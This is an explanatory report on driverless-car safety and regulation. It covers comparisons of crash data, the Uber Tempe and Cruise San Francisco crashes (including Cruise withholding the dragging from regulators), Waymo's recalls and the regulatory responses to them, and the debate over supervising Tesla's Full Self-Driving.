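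Some evidence suggests that crash rates differ between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early services in San Francisco, using about one million driverless miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise, and found that Cruise had the higher crash rate. The samples were small and from an early period, but the difference is a reason not to treat Waymo's results as typical of the industry.

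Even Waymo's own crash record is an uncertain guide to how safe its cars will be in a new city. In the pricing paper, Jang estimated how much an insurer should rely on Waymo's record in each of four cities and how much on the average across all four. The estimated weight for a city's own record was only 12% to 46%. For a city with no record, an insurer would have to rely entirely on evidence from elsewhere.

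Researchers who lack mileage data for other companies can still study the mix of crash types. In the November 2026 paper on crash types, Jang collected 2,450 incidents from every company that reports automated-vehicle crashes to NHTSA. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the descriptions into standard categories. Jang then compared the driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers.

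Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated car ran into another vehicle about one eighth as often as another vehicle ran into it, whereas human drivers are equally likely to hit or be hit. The pattern was similar when the company with the most crashes was excluded, but the margin of error was much wider.

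These results show what kinds of crashes automated cars have, but not how often they crash. If a company's cars had ten times as many crashes of every type as Waymo's, the mix would be identical, so Jang's method would not detect the difference. Waymo's cars also account for 79% of the driverless incidents in the comparison, even under the broader of Jang's two definitions of driverless operation.

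The paper also identifies problems with the federal data. Waymo records a driverless car's operator as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator, so a researcher who searches for "none" finds 455 Waymo incidents and only one from any other company. Towing is also an unreliable sign of serious damage. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 for the other vehicle, partly because fleets collect cars that are not badly damaged but cannot resume driving themselves.

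Companies write the crash descriptions, and their wording can influence the analysis. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the AI model, using the descriptions, gave the same result for only seven of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main result on rear-end collisions. Many descriptions also omit basic facts, such as whether an airbag inflated.

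Since June 2025, NHTSA has not required companies to report the most minor damage, which makes the records easier to compare with crashes by human drivers. But David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the reporting system still isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, and to say whether a human was supervising. Without that requirement, a company with a poor crash rate can hide it by not publishing its mileage.

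## The Uber and Cruise crashes and what they changed

Investigations of two crashes revealed far more than crash rates do about how a company manages risk and how it behaves after something goes badly wrong. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and in October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Neither company still develops its own robotaxis.

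### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At about ten at night, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any marked crossing. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental ADS was approaching at about 44 miles per hour, with a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

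| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
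| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and gentle slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time for the car to stop, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It therefore failed to predict that she would end up in front of the car, even though she was walking steadily across the road.

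When the software finally predicted a collision, Uber's emergency procedure made matters worse. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required very abrupt braking or braking at more than 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity. The software then waited one second before braking, to rule out a false alarm and give the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. After that, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

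The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

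Uber relied on Vasquez to handle emergencies. Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone, spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation, because people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely fails. Vasquez, the operator, had already completed the same route 73 times with the automated driving system in control.

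### Uber's safety culture and its regulators

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety. About five months before the crash, the company went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019).

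Uber could have known that its operators were not always watching the road. It had cameras pointed at them. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings, but they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber also trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside marked crosswalks, but its engineers had not designed the software to account for them.

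The NTSB concluded that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash, as did Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. Arizona let companies test without submitting an application as long as a person was in the car. Uber had sent cars there in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB finished its report in late 2019, other companies could still test in the state under the same rules.

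NHTSA had published guidance that listed 12 safety topics, but it did not check how well companies addressed them. Only 16 developers had submitted a voluntary self-assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the assessments compulsory and evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied by letter the following March, but six years later the assessments were still voluntary. But the NTSB also told the Senate in testimony that automated vehicles and collision-avoidance systems could significantly reduce crashes and deaths.

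Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The criminal courts therefore dealt only with the operator's conduct, although the NTSB had found that Uber's management decisions contributed to the death.

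Uber resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two operators in each car and a camera that alerted supervisors when the driver looked away. It removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and set up a safety department. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its new software braked early enough to avoid Herzberg. The result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other situations, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one. In December 2020, Uber sold the unit to Aurora, another developer.

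### The August 2023 vote

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night. The city's fire department had objected, citing 55 cases that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for example by blocking fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. The city could not veto the decision because it belonged to the state.

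John Reynolds, a commissioner who had worked as a lawyer for Cruise, acknowledged that there was not yet enough data to compare the cars with human drivers, but voted in favour because of the cars' potential to improve safety. Genevieve Shiroma voted against because she first wanted more information about the fire department's complaints.

A week later, a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine on its way to an emergency collided, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The fire department's complaints were evidence that the cars handled unusual situations badly, which was reason enough to expand more slowly, even though the department had not predicted the more serious crash that followed in October.

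### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact (Fortune, 2024), and the car began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her.

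Police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault, and a human driver in the robotaxi's place might have hit the woman too. But a person who had just run someone over would probably not have driven on. The robotaxi drove on to reach a minimal risk condition, which is what regulators usually want. Cruise had programmed its cars to drive up to 100 feet to find a safe place to stop, and this one stopped sooner only because it detected interference with a tyre.

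### What Cruise told the authorities

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise filed the firm's report with the Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The report shows that at 3:45 the next morning a Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging, and that more than 100 employees knew of it before the company briefed any officials.

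Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. For the briefings, staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions. Here is what happened:

| Authority | What it saw or heard on 3 October | What Cruise provided later |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems; Cruise did not mention the dragging | Nothing further; the office did not ask |
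| NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out; Cruise did not mention the dragging | The full video that afternoon, but two written reports that omitted the dragging |
| California DMV | Disputed: the DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped, while most Cruise staff present recalled playing all of it; Cruise did not mention the dragging | The full video on 13 October |
| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, several times and without problems; officials noticed the movement and asked about it | Answers to their questions at the meeting |
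| Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that did not mention the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | The full video on 19 October, with a written account that mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |

Cruise's staff understood that the dragging mattered. While preparing to brief NHTSA, a company lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case anyone asked. Nobody did, and the team did not raise it. Hours after senior staff had learned otherwise, Cruise's press office was still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. NHTSA required written reports to describe what happened after a crash, but a paralegal prepared Cruise's first two with little supervision from its lawyers.

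Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them, reasoning that a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video the same day or played it repeatedly for city officials. But it also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

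The investigation had other limits. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators and could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both General Motors and Cruise, and that its report contains almost nothing about how the two companies dealt with each other after the crash. One exception is that General Motors urged Cruise to include the dragging in its third report to NHTSA, which Cruise did.

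### Suspension, recall and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city. In November, it recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would have kept the car still after the October crash. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month, and in December Cruise cut 24% of its staff. In January 2024 the company apologised for "breaching the trust of our regulators, the media, and the public", according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

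By then, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Three penalties followed in 2024:

- **June:** Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case over withheld information. It had first offered $75,000.
- **September:** Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.
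- **November:** Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. In return, the prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case.

The November admission is hard to reconcile with the view that Cruise merely communicated badly. It does not directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent, because the admission concerned a written report. When Cruise announced the firm's findings, it said that conclusion applied to its oral briefings on 3 October.

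All three penalties were for what Cruise reported, not how its car drove. They totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved its engineers to driver assistance. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

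### Would prior approval have caught the faults?

A driving test might not have exposed the fault in Uber's software. If the software had consistently recognised a test dummy as a pedestrian, it could have predicted from its movement that the dummy would cross the road. To expose the fault, examiners would probably have had to make the dummy push a bicycle, as the British organisation Thatcham Research did when it tested the Volvo's own braking after the crash.

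Uber's weak safeguards would have been easier to find than the software fault. An examiner who read the test plan could have asked why the car didn't alert its operator in an emergency, and how Uber made sure that a lone operator stayed attentive. Pennsylvania began to ask similar questions in July 2018, partly because of the Tempe crash. For tests above 25 miles per hour, its guidance called for a second operator or extra training. Its permits were voluntary, but all six companies that applied had to supply more information before they got one. A similar review in Arizona might well have prevented Herzberg's death, even if nobody had found the software fault.

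Cruise's case is harder for supporters of prior approval to explain, because two state agencies had already given the company permission and neither caught the fault. Supporters could reply that California relied heavily on the company's own declarations and had no independent engineer examine the software. NHTSA's 2017 guidance included behaviour after a crash among its 12 topics, so an examiner working through them would have had reason to ask how the car could tell whether someone was underneath it. The full sequence of events in San Francisco was rare, but any car that hits a pedestrian may end up on top of them.

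Supporters of early deployment can argue that the Tempe crash mainly shows that companies need better testing procedures, because the car was a prototype with a human supervisor. They can also point out that California used its existing powers to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road within about three weeks of the crash. This is a fair defence of acting after harm, but it depends on regulators finding out what happened.

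### Why candour mattered

The DMV judges a company's cars largely on information from the company. If Cruise left out the worst part of a crash, the department could not tell whether the rest of the fleet was safe to keep on the road. This was urgent because other Cruise cars had the same fault. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that day for a meeting the company had originally arranged to discuss expanding its fleet. The cars stayed in service for another three weeks.

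It is impossible to know whether the DMV would have suspended Cruise for the dragging alone. Honesty might not have saved Cruise's permit, since Uber lost permission to test in Arizona even though it gave the NTSB detailed data from its car. But an honest account on 3 October would have let the DMV consider restricting the fleet immediately and given Cruise a better chance of negotiating limits short of a full suspension.

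Regulators can enforce candour only if they discover what a company has left out. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. If Cruise had given every agency the same incomplete account, it might have kept its permit longer.

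## How regulators have handled Waymo's failures

Waymo is the best available test of whether regulators can find and correct faults once driverless cars are in service. It runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States, and its cars crash much less often than human drivers. But since September 2025 they have passed stopped school buses, blocked streets during a power cut and driven into closed freeway lanes. Most of these incidents did not end in a crash, so they hardly affect the crash statistics.

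By late November 2026, Waymo had filed at least five recalls over this kind of behaviour. Because the company owns every car, it doesn't have to notify owners. It installs new software or stops using the cars in certain conditions, and files a description with NHTSA.

| Recall filed | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software, installed by 17 November 2025 |
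| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Tighter weather limits and new maps, in place by 20 April |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software, installed by 29 June |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |
| November 2026 | Responded wrongly to an officer directing traffic | New software, installed by 6 November |

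In three of the five cases, Waymo had already changed its cars by the time it filed the recall. The flood remedy was temporary, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final one.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software is also designed to avoid holding up buses. In August 2025, the company released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on too early. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

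NHTSA learned from a news report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. Waymo's own monitoring picked up a case on the same date. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped at a side street, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along its other side. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought other cases had likely occurred.

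Much of the evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras. The district documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district that new software would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. In a 24 November email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall.

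Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the pause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its updated cars already handled school buses better than human drivers. NHTSA asked for more information but did not order the cars off the road.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had "active signals". The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five human drivers passed the bus. The Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop, which supports the company's view that people set a low standard here. But the November software could not have prevented this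 violation, because the remote worker made the mistake.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second investigation, called a recall query, into whether the remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the new software.

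Having more incidents after the fix than before it does not prove that the fix failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted nearly a year. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 2.5. Waymo's weekly mileage had also doubled by February, so the rate per mile would have fallen further.

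Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the real figures, because the agency withheld the totals from its public filing as confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points this out and quotes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. If that is true, the cars have probably improved. But some violations don't result in citations, including the one Waymo detected on 22 September.

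### Remote assistance

The mistake in Austin drew attention to Waymo's remote assistance workers, who respond to requests from the cars or offer advice while the software continues to steer and brake. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo has remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a team based in the United States, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car.

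Waymo (2026) disclosed that in February 2026 it had about 70 workers on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on a normal day, but if one car in ten needed help at once because of a power cut, the 70 workers would receive 300 requests. Something similar happened during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, and Waymo temporarily suspended service.

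Much of the public information about remote assistance exists because Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent 14 questions to seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, in February 2026. His office found that the companies tolerate different delays in the connection between car and worker, which suggests that each decides for itself how much delay is dangerous. All of the companies said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

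Markey's office noted that the January incident casts doubt on that assurance. In Austin, the car relied on the worker to interpret the bus's signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer, though a car may be able to reject an instruction to drive into an obstacle its sensors can see.

Regulators who examine only the software will miss how many people support it, how well those people are trained and how quickly they can respond. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote helper are acceptably safe together. Koopman considers the remote workers effectively drivers. Waymo rejects that description because the workers do not steer, but the Austin worker's answer determined whether the car passed the bus.

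Markey asked NHTSA in March to investigate the companies' remote operations. In July, the agency invited comments on new guidance that would cover remote assistance, but guidance does not bind companies.

### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road from between two vehicles. An empty Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

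When a Waymo car struck a child near a school, the company reported the crash to NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation five days later. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car was cautious enough given the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

The car was within the 25-mile-per-hour speed limit, although a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. It had slowed to less than 6 miles per hour when it hit the girl, according to McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026). Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

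A rough calculation shows why NHTSA's question is still worth asking. Under steady braking, stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If the car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour before the impact, the highest speed from which it could have stopped in the same distance was:

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 miles per hour

So if the car had been going just over one mile per hour slower and had braked at the same point, it probably would not have touched her. Waymo may be right that its car did better than an attentive person would have at the same speed. But a careful driver might have been driving more slowly before the child appeared, like the driver who slowed for the parked van in the earlier invented example.

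Both federal investigations were still under way in late November, so there is no official finding on whether Waymo should change how its cars drive near schools.

### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, three years after San Francisco's fire department complained about robotaxis, NHTSA sent a letter about the problem to all developers of driverless cars. The agency had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones.

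NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", or design weakness, treating the incidents as a defect in the cars rather than a series of rare accidents.

The letter was otherwise mild. It named no company and set no standard or penalty. Developers had to bring solutions to meetings that NHTSA planned to schedule by the end of July, and the agency warned that it would use its enforcement powers against any that failed to act. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, contrasts it with a bill from Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, which would give companies specific duties:

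- They would have to run an emergency hotline day and night that responds within 30 seconds.
- Officials could order driverless cars to stay out of an area for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply.
- NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how the cars support emergency work.

Companies that broke these rules would face civil penalties.

One of Waymo's November recalls involved a car that was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A person would normally remember the officer's last signal and wait. Waymo had updated all its cars by 6 November, but it is too early to know whether the update works.

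### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it tracked planned closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars.

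The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones more reliably and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

The improvement did not last, or did not go far enough. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo tried to get past them. Video of an officer swerving in front of the car spread widely online.

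The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. A spokesman told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" to the public because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

The order became public six days later. Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. The company said that nobody had been hurt and, according to Potter, described the incidents as "largely isolated". That description is hard to accept after 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, with a recall in between.

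On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 cars. By the end of the month it still had no permanent fix, so its remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

### California's powers

The DMV could act quickly because, unlike NHTSA, it does not have to prove a defect. It can restrict or suspend a company's permit when it considers the company's cars unsafe, and the company must then persuade the DMV to lift the order.

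Regulators can also impose restrictions narrower than California's 2023 suspension of Cruise. This makes it easier for them to act early, since they don't have to choose between closing a service and doing nothing.

Police in California also have a newer way to report bad driving by self-driving cars. A ticket for a moving violation normally goes to the driver, so officers could do little about a car without one. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, lets them issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must report it to the DMV. The notices began in July 2026. They give the DMV a record of violations that did not cause a crash, but they do not carry an automatic fine.

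That record could be more useful than fines. Austin's school district charged $300 for passing a bus, so tickets for all 19 violations would have cost Waymo only $5,700. Losing access to freeways costs it far more.

### NHTSA's capacity

California's orders apply only within the state, so the country as a whole depends on NHTSA, which has been shrinking. Its staff fell 30%, from 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Congress also gave the agency $23 million less for 2026 than the reduced budget the administration requested.

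These figures cover the whole agency and do not show how many people investigate driverless cars. The two files on Waymo's cars near schools list the same investigator, which might mean that the team is small or that one person specialises in driverless cars. But the work is growing. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that 2,000 Waymo cars used the software under investigation, and the recalls of November 2026 covered more than twice as many. Waymo hopes to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

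NHTSA was slow even when it had more staff. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered it to write 22 safety and fuel-economy rules. By 2022 it had finished six, all late. More money would therefore not solve the problem completely, though it is hard to see how the agency could check every important software change with 30% fewer people.

### Whether acting afterwards works

Supporters of the present system can point out that the faults were discovered and that nobody was seriously injured in the school-bus, Santa Monica or freeway incidents. Waymo's engineers diagnosed the school-bus fault and updated every car within about two months of the first known case. When the freeway fix proved inadequate, California removed the cars from freeways without closing a service that appears to prevent many injuries elsewhere.

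Critics say the same events show that regulators depend on other people to find problems. A news report prompted the first school-bus investigation, and bus cameras supplied much of the evidence. The criticism is only partly fair, because Waymo detected some incidents itself and reported the Santa Monica crash immediately. But the federal reporting order covers crashes, so it does not require a company to report a car that enters a construction zone and misses the workers. Regulators may learn of that danger only by chance or if the company tells them.

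The critics have a stronger case about the fixes. Waymo tested its own school-bus software and decided for itself when to return to freeways in June. In both cases, its cars later made similar mistakes. Some of the later violations may have had new causes, as the one in Austin did, but a regulator still needs to know whether children and construction workers are safe from the cars.

Regulators deserve some credit for limiting the danger, but much less for confirming that it was gone. NHTSA opened its inquiry into the school-bus remedy almost a year after Waymo finished installing it. The agency could have asked earlier for the number of violations per million miles before and after the update, and published the answer. That would not have required a new driving test or a federal licence.

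California has now gone further by requiring Waymo to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to the state's freeways. The company again needs approval in advance, but only for freeway driving, and officials have a good idea of what to test from its earlier failures. The department has not said how long its review will take.

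## Tesla and the line between driver assistance and self-driving

California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways because a car that drives itself needs the DMV's permission. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes, changes lanes and stops for traffic lights on many of the same roads without that permission. Tesla classifies it as Level 2 driver assistance, so the person behind the wheel is legally the driver even when the software does nearly all the driving.

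This classification lets a system reach the public much faster. NHTSA estimates that about 3.2 million American cars have FSD, roughly 800 times as many as Waymo operates.

| | Driver assistance, such as FSD | Automated driving system, such as Waymo's |
|---|---|---|
| California permit | None | One for testing, another for public use |
| Who answers for a traffic violation in California | The driver | The company |
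| Crash with a tow but no injury or inflated airbag | The company need not tell NHTSA | The company must tell NHTSA |

The lighter rules make sense if the human reliably catches the software's mistakes. Most of the dispute over Tesla is about whether people can do that.

### Why people supervise badly

The NTSB noted after the Tempe crash that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, said in WardsAuto's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving approved for public roads in The Netherlands* that drivers struggle to take over again after a long period of reduced engagement. Drivers can therefore become worse at supervising the software as it becomes more reliable.

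Suppose, with invented figures, that an early version makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver fails to catch one in 10,000 of them. The car crashes once every million miles. A later version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has come to trust it and fails to catch one in 50. The car now crashes every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the software is 100 times as reliable. If the software kept improving, it would eventually need so little help that the driver's inattention hardly mattered, but millions of people would have to use the more dangerous versions first.

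Carmakers try to prevent this by monitoring the driver. Older Teslas only sensed pressure on the steering wheel, which an owner could imitate by jamming an orange into it, according to InsideEVs. Newer ones use a camera to watch the driver's eyes. This should help, but Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that a congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works. The videos don't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, because people have little reason to film drivers who stay awake.

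Other carmakers have the same problem. On 31 March 2026, the NTSB concluded its investigation of two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system for motorways. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements", and applied the finding to the whole industry.

### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA spent nearly three years investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older system, which mainly keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and looked for patterns in 467 of them. In 78 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react but failed to brake or steer out of danger, according to Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths*.

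NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. The agency attributed the misuse partly to Autopilot's design, because it considered the controls and warnings too weak, in some circumstances, for a system that needs constant supervision.

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA. The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes it as covering every model with any version of Autopilot, which came to more than two million cars. The remedy was new software with more controls and alerts. By April 2024, NHTSA was investigating whether the remedy worked, because updated cars had crashed and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns, Quartz reported. NHTSA later had the same doubts about Waymo's school-bus software.

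### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

In October 2025, NHTSA began to investigate traffic violations by cars using FSD. It had 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla drove into a junction against a red light. Other cars entered the opposing lane during or after a turn. A driver has very little time to correct such a mistake, and may be slower to react if the car has already stopped properly at hundreds of other lights.

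The agency's other investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla added software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, in which this software gave no warning or warned too late. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

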